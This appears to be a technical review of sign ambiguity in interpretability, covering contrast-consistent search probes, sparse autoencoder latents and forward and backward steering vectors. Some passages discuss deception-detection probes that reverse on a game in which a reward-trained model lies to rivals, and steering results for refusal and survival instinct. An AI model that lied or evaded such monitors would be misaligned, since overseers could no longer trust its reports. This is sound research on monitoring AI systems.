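|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first two rows show opposite answers to the question with the same loss. Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and constant term changes every output p to 1 − p, which turns the first row into the second for every question at once. The last two rows show that the original loss isn't fully symmetric, but the asymmetry comes from a bias towards low outputs that is unrelated to truth. Reversing the probe never changes the corrected loss.

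*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method's final answer depends only on the sign of θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻), where θ is the probe's weight vector and φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two normalised hidden states, so reversing θ reverses every answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the method as probing for "an axis in activation space" and notes that it still needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

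Later variants also leave the sign open. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) looks for a mirror plane that reflects one member of each pair onto the other. The reflection is I − 2wwᵀ, which is the same matrix for w and −w. Schouten and Bloem's 2025 method finds its directions as eigenvectors, so the negative of each solution is also a solution, as with principal components. Their method no longer depends on a random starting point, but it doesn't determine which end of a direction corresponds to true.

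### Choosing the sign afterwards

Burns and colleagues tried both signs on labelled test questions and kept the more accurate one, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as 70% accurate. The average accuracy under this rule was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The 71.2% figure therefore measures how well the axis separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its sign.

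The rule uses very little information from the labels. If a probe with the correct sign is right 71% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 labelled questions picks that sign about 99% of the time. The same arithmetic would apply to a valence axis found without labels. Trying both signs and keeping the better one also inflates accuracy only slightly, since random guesses on 400 test questions would score about 52%. Fry and colleagues found that randomly chosen directions averaged about 64%, so many of them must separate true from false answers to some extent. They conclude that the method works because of the contrast pairs rather than the particular loss.

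Burns and colleagues also propose a way to tell which of the probe's groups is true without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" in different groups. If the groups correspond to truth and falsehood, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The group that contains the "and" sentence is therefore the false one. They say this is possible in principle, if the model can handle such combinations.

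The rule works because a sentence joined by "and" is false if either part is false, but true only if both parts are true. It also requires knowing which word means "and". If we swapped true with false and "and" with "or" throughout, every law of logic would still hold, so the data alone would still allow two readings. Knowing what "and" means lets us choose between them without labels. A similar rule might orient a harmfulness axis, because a request that combines a harmful part with a harmless one is usually still harmful. We would have to test whether a given probe scores such combinations close to their harmful parts.

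The missing sign matters a lot when researchers use these probes to judge a model's values. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied contrast-consistent search to 16 models, using matched harmful and safe statements. They call a pattern "safe-aligned" if the probe gives high scores to agreeing with the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one, and "harm-aligned" if it does the opposite.

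For example, suppose the probe scores the safe statement 0.9 with "Yes" and 0.1 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.2 with "Yes" and 0.8 with "No". Sadiekh and colleagues define two measures of consistency, which are 0.01 and 0.26 here. Reversing the probe changes the scores to 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 but leaves both measures unchanged. The measures are useful for checking whether a probe treats opposite statements as opposites, but they can't distinguish a safe-aligned pattern from a harm-aligned one, because reversing the probe turns one into the other. A harm-aligned result could therefore come from a probe with the wrong sign. Before concluding that a model internally endorses harmful statements, researchers would need to fix the sign using something else, such as plain factual questions on which the probe also works.

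### More than one sign is open

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss leaves far more than the overall sign undetermined. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 and 0 for questions with the property and 0 and 1 for the others. They also prove that replacing p with 1 − p for any selection of questions leaves a probe's corrected loss unchanged. Reversing the whole probe is the special case where every question is selected. With 600 questions, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, and knowing the overall sign only halves that number.

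A linear probe can't necessarily produce all of these patterns, so the one that training finds depends on what stands out in the hidden states. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and gave them to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance. PCA and a clustering method separated the prompts by their last word, and so did contrast-consistent search from a substantial number of its random starting points. In another experiment, they added a statement that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion, or perhaps just whether the word in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Reversing such a probe doesn't help, because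 an accuracy of 50% would stay at 50%.

Schouten and Bloem propose an explanation for why the probe tends to find prominent features. They trained probes on five data sets using only one of the two terms in the loss. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the second term, which rewards extreme outputs, but between 60% and 70% with only the first. Rewarding extreme outputs pushes the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, so the method finds truth mainly when truth is what varies most between the two texts of a pair. On less suitable data, the result depended on the random starting point. For SNLI, a collection of statements about pictures, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 starts.

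### A reversed sign or a different concept

Labels don't remove this problem if two concepts have the same labels throughout the training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the correct answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials receives the same labels whether the researcher calls them "truth" or "correct answer for this speaker". Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

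Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 if the true bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and that the second coordinate encodes the answer the game requires in the same way. The table gives the scores of four probes, where a positive score is supposed to mean that the true bit is 1.

| Probe weights | Ally, bit 1: (1, 1) | Ally, bit 0: (−1, −1) | Rival, bit 1: (1, −1) | Rival, bit 0: (−1, 1) |
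|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The first probe is always right. The second is always wrong, but only because its sign is flipped, so multiplying its scores by −1 fixes it. The third probe depends more on the answer than on the truth, so it is right with every ally and wrong with every rival. The fourth is the third with its sign reversed, so it is wrong with every ally and right with every rival. Changing the sign fixes neither of these two, because they track a different concept that happened to agree with truth during training.

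Among allies, the difference in means is (2, 2), and both (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a positive dot product with it. Among rivals, the difference is (2, −2), and its dot product with (1, 2) is −2. w·d is guaranteed to be positive only for the texts used to compute d.

Jayabahu observed such reversals in trained models. A Gemma-2-9B model, rewarded for playing the game well, gave rivals a false answer in every test trial. It answered with one of two code letters, reassigned in each trial, so the probe could not simply detect a fixed output token. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Measured against the answer the game calls for, the same scores have an AUROC of 0.994, because the two figures must add up to 1. A probe with no information about the truth would score about 0.5. This one ranked the rival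 trials almost perfectly in reverse, so its low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

When Jayabahu trained a probe on labelled trials with both allies and rivals, its AUROC on the rival trials was 1.000. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between this probe and the first was between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas simply reversing the first probe's sign would have given −1. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The result does show that the information was still there in a linear form, but since the prompt states the bit, the probe may just read a retained copy of it.

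Aliasing allows a reversal but doesn't guarantee one. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. Testing a probe on more ally trials doesn't show whether it will reverse on rival trials. Jayabahu also tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under the same system prompt, one trained under that prompt and the other under a different one. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

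Choosing a sign by overall accuracy can also hide this kind of failure when a probe is trained without labels. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, which made up half the data. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes matched Alice's answers, so they were right about other topics and wrong about companies, and their overall accuracy was about 50% with either sign. The researchers could see that the company texts were reversed only after they set the sign using the other topics alone.

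Reversing the scores for rivals or companies only could repair these probes, but it requires knowing in which cases the concepts differ, and a monitor for deception can't assume that someone has already marked the deceptive cases. Even the probe that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of speaker did not always work in a second version of the game, where the prompt did not state the bit and the model had to work it out by comparing two quantities. On the reward-trained Gemma model, the earlier probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new version reached 1.000.

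## How sparse autoencoders give each feature one pole

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, as contrast-consistent search is, yet their latents have a sign. A latent is zero on most tokens and positive on a few, so "more active" has a definite meaning before anyone interprets it. For example, *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) mentions latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew script, and nobody had to choose which end of these to call positive. The usual SAE design gives every latent a positive end whatever the model is like, so the sign doesn't by itself show that the model's features already had an orientation.

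### Why reversing a latent changes it

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For a hidden state h, the encoder computes the activations

z = ReLU(Wᵀh + c),

and the decoder computes the reconstruction

ĥ = Dz + b.

Each column of W holds one latent's encoder weights, and each column of D is that latent's dictionary vector. The vector c holds the encoder's biases, and b is an *offset* that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the average of

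½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activation so that only a few latents are active on any one token. Researchers often fix the length of each dictionary vector at 1, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors.

In the earlier example, the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Suppose the offset is (1, 1) and one latent has the dictionary vector (1, 0). Its encoder subtracts 1 from the first coordinate and applies ReLU. For the harmful average, the encoder outputs 2, and the decoder returns (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 1). For the harmless average, the encoder outputs 0, and the decoder returns (1, 1).

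Independent component analysis (ICA) would let us replace 2 and (1, 0) with −2 and (−1, 0), but an SAE doesn't allow this because ReLU never outputs a negative number. If we reverse the latent's encoder weights, bias and dictionary vector, its score on the harmful average becomes −2, which ReLU replaces with 0. The decoder then returns (1, 1) for both averages, so the reversed latent no longer distinguishes them.

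To make a latent that points the other way, we also have to move the offset. With the offset at (3, 1), a latent with the dictionary vector (−1, 0) can output 0 on the harmful average and 2 on the harmless one, and the decoder again reconstructs both averages exactly. This latent activates on different texts from the old one, so the two differ by more than a sign convention. The two solutions also have different penalties unless harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

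A latent's orientation doesn't depend on the signs of the model's coordinates either. If we reversed the sign of every coordinate in the hidden states and changed the SAE's weights to match, every latent would still activate on the same texts.

The one-sidedness that makes a latent's orientation look intrinsic comes from the ReLU in the SAE, a second network that researchers train after the model. A ReLU or GELU unit inside the model differs because its activation function is part of the network that produces the output. If a model represented temperature symmetrically from cold to hot, the latents of a standard SAE would still be one-sided.

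### Sparsity without the restriction

Zhu and colleagues show that the restriction to non-negative activations is separate from sparsity. They treat the encoder as one step of a standard method for finding sparse codes. If u is a latent's score before the activation function, a ReLU with threshold λ outputs the z that minimises

½(z − u)² + λz

among all z ≥ 0. With λ = 1 and u = 3, the best value is 2. With u = −3, any positive z would increase both terms, so the best value is 0. If we allowed negative values and penalised |z| instead, the best value for u = −3 would be −2. The penalty on |z| produces sparsity equally well on both sides, and only the condition z ≥ 0 removes one of them.

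Two other common activation functions, JumpReLU and TopK, follow from the same condition with different penalties. JumpReLU's penalty is the same for every active latent, so the function leaves scores that reach a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. TopK's penalty allows at most k active latents, so the function keeps the k highest scores. Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which drops the condition and keeps the k scores furthest from zero. The table shows what each function does to the scores (3, −4, 1).

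| Activation function | Output |
|---|---|
| ReLU with λ = 1 | (2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 2 | (3, 0, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | (3, 0, 1) |
| AbsTopK with k = 2 | (3, −4, 0) |

Only AbsTopK keeps −4, the score furthest from zero. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, calls non-negativity a "common but non-essential choice". Non-negativity reflects the idea that each component should contribute in one direction.

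Zhu and colleagues argue that non-negative activations suit some concepts poorly. If male and female lie on opposite sides of the offset along one axis, a non-negative SAE needs two latents with opposite dictionary vectors to represent both, because a single latent can represent only one side.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such a case in artificial data with known features. Features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions. Latent 78 pointed along feature 1 and activated on every sample that contained that feature. If the sign of the cosine is ignored, latent 78 was also the closest match to feature 8, with a cosine of −0.9997, but it never activated on feature 8, and removing it had no effect on that feature. A matching rule that ignores the sign therefore counts both features as recovered. In the two SAEs of that experiment, every feature that seemed recovered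 but had no causal effect came from one of five opposite pairs.

Researchers who try to match a latent to a probe or a difference-in-means vector run the same risk. A cosine near −1 between a latent and a "kindness" direction would mean that the latent activates towards the cruel end, if it activates along that axis at all.

### Tests of two-sided latents

Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs with each of the three sparse activation functions (JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK) on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. They compared the SAEs on seven probing and steering tasks. The table shows scores for six of these tasks, averaged over the eight combinations of model and layer. Higher scores are better on all six.

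| Task | AbsTopK | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous biology knowledge | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding gaps in a general latent where a more specific one takes over | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Removing a misleading correlation from a classifier | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Disrupting one class without disrupting others | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Changing one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
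| Classifying texts from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied for best in one. Its advantage was most consistent in removing misleading correlations, for instance when a classifier has learned to identify nurses by their gender. It beat the next best method by 0.03 to 0.07 in all eight of those cases.

They also used the SAEs to steer Qwen and Gemma towards safer behaviour. Steering at layer 18 raised Qwen's score on HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. A difference-in-means vector reached 80.6 and did slightly better than AbsTopK in the other three combinations of model and layer. AbsTopK reduced general knowledge less than the other SAEs. Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.0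 with JumpReLU.

These results are good evidence that signed latents are useful, but weaker evidence that the model's concepts come in opposites, because the comparison gives each SAE the same number of dictionary vectors. A signed latent can add or subtract its vector, so an AbsTopK dictionary can do everything a non-negative dictionary could do with twice as many vectors in opposite pairs. Some of the advantage may come from this extra capacity. The HarmBench test also pushes the model only towards safety, so it doesn't test what the other side of the latent means.

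Signed latents also bring back the sign ambiguity of ICA. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman", but flipping the signs of both its activations and its decoder direction would give the same reconstructions. AbsTopK lets one latent represent both poles, but which pole is positive is a convention.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the capacity explanation more directly by giving signed SAEs only half as many latents. Each latent has a *dead zone* around zero. It outputs a positive number if its score is above the zone, a negative number if it is below, and zero otherwise. They trained these SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream halfway through Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

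With an average of 64 latents active per token, signed SAEs with 16,384 latents reconstructed hidden states about as well as non-negative SAEs with 32,768. The difference in R², the share of variance explained, ranged from −0.008 to +0.022. The share of latents that never activated was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed SAEs.

Two concepts can share a signed latent without being opposites. Between 4% and 77% of the signed latents regularly took both signs, depending on the model, the place in the network and the dictionary size. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between a latent's two sides. For example, one latent in Pythia-1B had "Parent Revolution" on one side and the names of media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. The judges also rarely found an opposition they could name between nearly opposite latents in non-negative SAEs.

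Wieciech and colleagues explain why a signed SAE might combine unrelated concepts. If two concepts never occur together and have exactly opposite directions, one vector can represent both without loss. If their directions are at right angles, one vector loses half of the squared length on average. Training therefore favours opposite directions, but an SAE with too few latents may combine concepts at right angles despite the loss.

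Pushing a single signed latent in opposite directions produced opposite effects, but a pair of opposite non-negative latents did not work this way. For small pushes, opposite effects follow from the linear approximation introduced at the start, so this result doesn't show that the two sides have opposite meanings.

### Latents that come in opposite pairs

Non-negative SAEs sometimes do learn both ends of an axis. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied *dense* latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. To see whether a latent has an opposite, they compare it with every other latent, multiply the cosine between the encoder weights by the cosine between the dictionary vectors, and take the largest product. Two latents that point in exactly opposite directions have two cosines of −1, so the product is 1. (Two identical latents would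 also give 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates.)

Most latents that were active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, which means they belonged to antipodal pairs. Latents that were active on more tokens tended to score higher, in both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 and with both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They removed the directions spanned by dense latents from the hidden states at layer 25 of Gemma, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of the same number of non-dense latents had no comparable effect. The dense signal is therefore present in the residual stream.

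This test can't explain the pairing, because removing a direction v also removes −v. Changing the activation function provides better evidence. Dorrell, who credits the finding to Sun and colleagues, reports that the pairs disappear with AbsTopK, which allows negative activations. The model and its texts produce a signal that is rarely zero, and when negative activations aren't allowed, the autoencoder splits that signal into two latents.

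Some antipodal pairs also lack a fixed meaning at either end. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each end of such pairs and used another language model to judge which end the continuation resembled. For the eleven best pairs, its verdict was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the continuation was compared with passages from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when it was compared with passages from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two ends mark which topic is active in the current text. If so, the ends have different effects within each text, but neither has a label that applies to every text.

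### When one latent is enough

Dorrell gives a mathematical account of when an SAE learns one latent and when it learns a pair. Suppose that hidden states vary along a single line and that λ is small enough for the SAE to reconstruct them almost perfectly. Every dictionary vector has length 1 and points up or down the line, so a text at position x needs a total activation of |x − b|, its distance from the offset b. Training keeps the average penalty low by placing the offset at the median, where the average distance is smallest.

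If some texts lie above the median and others below it, the SAE needs a latent for each side, and these two latents form an antipodal pair. But if more than half of the texts share the lowest value on the line, that value is the median and all the other texts lie above it, so one latent is enough. If more than half share the highest value, one latent pointing the opposite way is enough.

Dorrell proves that along a single line a third latent never reduces the loss, even when one cluster of texts lies far from the rest. In a simulation with ten latents available, only two became active. The result fits the dense latents well. A quantity that varies all the time, such as a token's position in its sentence, has texts on both sides of its median, and each latent of the pair is active at most half the time.

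What follows is an inference from this theorem, which Dorrell doesn't apply to harmfulness. Suppose harmless texts lie at 1 and harmful texts at 3, as in the earlier example. If the offset is at 1, each harmful text needs an activation of 2 and harmless texts need none. If the offset is at 3, each harmless text needs an activation of 2 and harmful texts need none. The table gives the average activation for both choices.

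| Share of harmful texts | Average activation with offset at 1 | Average activation with offset at 3 | The latent activates on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | harmful texts |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 | harmful texts |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | either or both |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | harmless texts |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | harmless texts |

The SAE therefore learns a latent for "harmful" when 10% of the texts are harmful and one for "harmless" when 90% are, although the language model is the same in every row. With equal shares of harmful and harmless texts, every offset from 1 to 3 gives the same average, and an offset strictly between 1 and 3 would need an antipodal pair, meaning two latents that point in opposite directions.

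For a two-valued variable, the SAE thus selects the rarer pole, as the skewness rule does, but for a different reason: the penalty is smaller when a latent activates on the rarer texts. SAEs that penalise the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations should also select the rarer pole, because their penalty is smallest when the offset equals the most common value.

(Real hidden states vary in thousands of dimensions, and one offset has to serve all of them. Dorrell shows that, with a weak penalty and enough latents, the best offset is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. A harmfulness axis needn't behave exactly as it would alone, but the penalty still favours an offset close to the bulk of the texts.)

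### An "evil" latent without a "good" one

A researcher might search an SAE's latents and find one that activates on cruelty but none that activates on kindness. This could mean that the model has an evil feature and no good one, but it could also result from the texts, the penalty, the size of the dictionary or the activation function.

The texts alone could give a feature one pole. Suppose that cruel texts lie at −1 on an axis, neutral texts at 0 and kind texts at 1. Dorrell's theorem then implies that a sparse autoencoder would learn different latents from three collections of texts.

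| Cruel, neutral and kind texts | Offset | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 90%, 4% | 0 | one for cruel texts and one for kind texts |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −1 | one, with activation 1 on neutral texts and 2 on kind texts |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 1 | one, with activation 1 on neutral texts and 2 on cruel texts |

In the bottom row, the texts that most activate the latent are all cruel, so a researcher who looks only at those texts would probably call it a cruelty latent. The dictionary has no kindness latent because the offset already includes kindness. A collection of polite replies from a chat model might resemble this row. The middle row would support the opposite claim, that the model has a good feature but no evil one.

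The penalty can prevent texts at one pole from activating any feature if that pole lies close to the offset. For a text at position x on a line, Dorrell's formula gives an activation of |x − b| − λ, or zero if that is negative. Suppose λ is 0.5, and 90% of texts are neutral and lie at 0, 6% are cruel and lie at −3, and 4% are kind and lie at 0.4. The best offset is then about −0.01. Cruel texts get an activation of about 2.5, but kind texts get zero because they are less than 0.5 from the offset. The model distinguishes kind texts from neutral ones, but the SAE leaves the difference in its reconstruction error.

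Counting latents is even less reliable, because their number depends on the dictionary's size. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, texts that lie in different directions from the offset get different latents. If the cruel texts include threats, insults and descriptions of torture, each in its own direction, and the kind texts all lie in one direction, a large SAE could have three "bad" latents and one "good" one. A smaller SAE might merge the three bad latents. In one study that Dorrell cites, a latent for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded plain text when the SAE was larger.

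A latent's label can also fail on new texts. Dorrell applied an SAE trained on English web pages to other collections of text. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", but was active much more widely on French Wikipedia. By analogy, a latent that picks out rare harmful passages on the web might be active on almost everything in a collection of harmful requests, so it would no longer distinguish one request from another.

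Allowing negative activations reveals both poles only for some mixes of texts. With the texts in the top row of the table, a single signed latent could be positive on kind texts and negative on cruel ones. The offset for the bottom row still lies at the kind end, because the penalty on |z| is again smallest at the median. Every other text is then on the same side of the offset, so the latent uses only one sign. To see both poles in the second case, a researcher would have to change the mix of texts as well as the activation function.

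The table lists a separate check for each possible source of the missing latent.

| Possible source | Check |
|---|---|
| The mix of texts places the offset at the kind end | Train again on mostly neutral texts, with equal numbers of cruel and kind ones |
| The penalty suppresses mild kindness | Reduce λ, and look for kindness in the reconstruction error |
| The dictionary is too small, or splits one pole more finely | Compare several sizes, and group latents before counting them |
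| Non-negative activations lose a side | Train with signed activations on mostly neutral texts |
| Training happened to find one dictionary among several | Repeat it from different random starting points |

The last check is necessary because, as Zhu and colleagues note, SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points can learn quite different dictionaries. Removing directions and retraining, as Sun and colleagues did, would show whether the hidden states contain a signal along the axis but, for the reason given above, not which pole the model represents.

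The researcher could also skip the SAE and compare the model's average hidden states for texts labelled cruel, neutral and kind. If kind and neutral texts differ only in ways unrelated to kindness, while cruel texts differ clearly from both, the asymmetry is in the model's hidden states for those texts, not in the SAE's dictionary. These checks matter most when someone uses a single latent to explain or monitor behaviour, as researchers have done with latents for misaligned personas.

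### The absence of a bridge

One could defend ordinary SAEs by arguing that most sparse concepts are one-sided. A text may or may not mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but no text contains its opposite. Almost all texts don't mention the bridge, so a latent that is usually zero describes the concept well. A signed latent would have an unused side that training might fill with something unrelated.

The evidence largely supports this reply. In the audit by Wieciech and colleagues, judges rarely found a nameable opposition, even in latents that could represent one. Sun and colleagues found that latents active on fewer tokens tend to have lower antipodality scores. If most sparse concepts had an equally prominent opposite, many rare latents should have a partner, as in the top row of the table of cruel and kind texts. Many apparently don't, although a partner could also be missing because its texts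 were too rare or too close to the offset.

The reply leaves open how a model represents evil. A recipe, a bus timetable and an act of generosity are all "not cruel", so the absence of cruelty is as unspecific as the absence of the bridge. Kindness is more specific, and it could lie at the opposite pole from cruelty, in a direction of its own, or in several directions. If an SAE found one latent for cruelty and another for kindness, their dictionary vectors would still have to be compared to distinguish these possibilities. A cosine near −1 would mean they share an axis, while a cosine near 0 would mean each has its own "off" end and neither is the reverse of the other.

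## Whether steering forwards and backwards are mirror images

A researcher can push a hidden state either way along an axis by adding or subtracting a steering vector, whether a sparse autoencoder gives that axis one latent or two. If the two pushes have exactly opposite effects on the output, the poles differ only in sign. If both have the same effect, the output doesn't distinguish the poles. In between, one push may have a larger effect than the other, and that difference wouldn't depend on how the poles are named.

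### Odd and even parts

Let m(h) be the log-odds of one answer over another when the hidden state at some layer is h. For a push of strength a along v,

m(h + av) = m(h) + a(g·v) + ½a²(vᵀHv) + …

Here g contains the rates at which m changes with each coordinate, H contains the rates at which those rates change, and the dots stand for terms in a³ and higher powers. A backward push replaces a with −a. This reverses the sign of the term in a but leaves the term in a² unchanged, because (−a)² = a².

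Write Δ(a) for the effect of the push, m(h + av) − m(h). The effects of the two pushes together have an odd part and an even part:

odd part = [Δ(a) − Δ(−a)]/2,

even part = [Δ(a) + Δ(−a)]/2.

If steering forwards and backwards had exactly mirrored effects, the two effects would sum to zero. Their sum, which is twice the even part of Δ, measures how far they are from being mirror images. The table shows an invented example with Δ(a) = 2a − ½a².

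| Strength a | Effect of +a | Effect of −a | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | −0.205 | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| 6 | −6 | −30 | 12 | −18 |

At a strength of 0.1, steering forwards and steering backwards appear to have equal and opposite effects, but at a strength of 6 both lower the log-odds. The part of the effect that is the same in both directions grows with the square of the strength, so the asymmetry is easy to miss when steering is weak.

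Reversing v swaps the two effects, which changes the sign of the odd part but not of the even part. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of both. Neither choice affects which pole has the larger effect, because Δ(a)² − Δ(−a)² equals four times the product of the two parts. In the table, the product is negative in every row, so the backward push is always the stronger one. If we reversed v, the product would be positive, and the stronger push would still lead to the same pole. (The answer also stays the same in a model with relabelled coordinates, provided that v changes with them.)

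The effect of a push on the final context vector has no even part, because the log-odds there are exactly f·u. At earlier layers, the push passes through units that respond differently to increases and decreases. If a ReLU unit has an input of 0.5, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1, but lowering it by 1 lowers the output by only 0.5. The odd part of this response is 0.75 and the even part is 0.25. There is therefore good reason to expect some asymmetry in a real model, though how much is an open question.

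A common measure of steering can't detect whether steering forwards and backwards have unequal effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* plots the average log-odds at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and takes the slope of the best straight line as the "steerability" of a behaviour. On a symmetric range of strengths, the even part of the curve, which is the same at strengths a and −a, doesn't affect this slope. The curves 2a and 2a + a² both have a slope of 2, though the second rises by 5.25 at one end and falls by only 0.75 at the other. The curve a² has a slope of zero, the same as a vector with no effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also measures steerability by a fitted slope.

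### Equal pushes, unequal percentages

Many studies report probabilities or percentages instead of log-odds, which can make steering look asymmetric when its effects on the log-odds are symmetric. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" over "no" start at −3, which is a 4.7% probability of "yes" if these are the only two answers. If steering forwards adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability rises by about 22 percentage points, to 26.9%. If steering backwards subtracts 2, the probability falls by only about 4 points, to 0.7%.

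| Baseline log-odds | Baseline probability | After +2 | After −2 | Change upwards | Change downwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 0.7% | 22.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 0 | 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 38.1 points | 38.1 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 73.1% | 4.1 points | 22.2 points |

The top and bottom rows differ only in where the model started. Taken alone, the top row might suggest that a behaviour is easier to induce than to suppress, while the bottom row would suggest the reverse.

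Log-odds are the natural scale here because the last step of the model is linear in them, but other scales are possible. If m rises steadily along v for a given text, the scale can always be stretched until the forward and backward effects on that text look equal. But stretching can't turn a rise into a fall. If steering in either direction lowers the log-odds of an answer on the same text, it also lowers the answer's probability, so the asymmetry isn't an artefact of the scale.

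This protection applies to single texts but not to averages. Suppose a push moves one text from log-odds of 3 to 8 and another from 3 to −1. The average log-odds rise by 0.5, but the average probability falls by about 32 points, because the first text's probability was already close to 1 and could barely rise.

### Tests that push both ways

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model in both directions on seven sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour. It compared several ways of computing the vector, and for each one used separate validation questions to pick the best positive and the best negative strength. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, for a difference-in-means vector and for the first principal component of the hidden states.

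| | Difference in means, forwards | Difference in means, backwards | Principal component, forwards | Principal component, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 85.7% | 24.3% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 23.3% | 64.9% | 63.7% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 22.1% | 54.8% | 33.6% |

The difference-in-means vectors clearly have an odd part, since the forward and backward figures are far apart for all seven behaviours. We can't tell whether they also have an even part, because the figures don't include the probability for the unsteered model. If that probability were 60% for refusal, the forward push would have added about 28 points and the backward push would have removed about 37, but if it were 40%, the forward push would look much stronger than the backward one. The forward and backward strengths may also differ in size, so the scale artefact isn't ruled out.

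Steering forwards and backwards along the principal component gave almost the same probability of refusal. A comparison with no steering is needed to tell whether both pushes changed the model in the same way or neither did much, though the second explanation is much more likely. Im and Li plot the hidden states for one behaviour, acceptance of correction, and find that the texts with matching and non-matching answers differ along a line nearly at right angles to this kind of vector.

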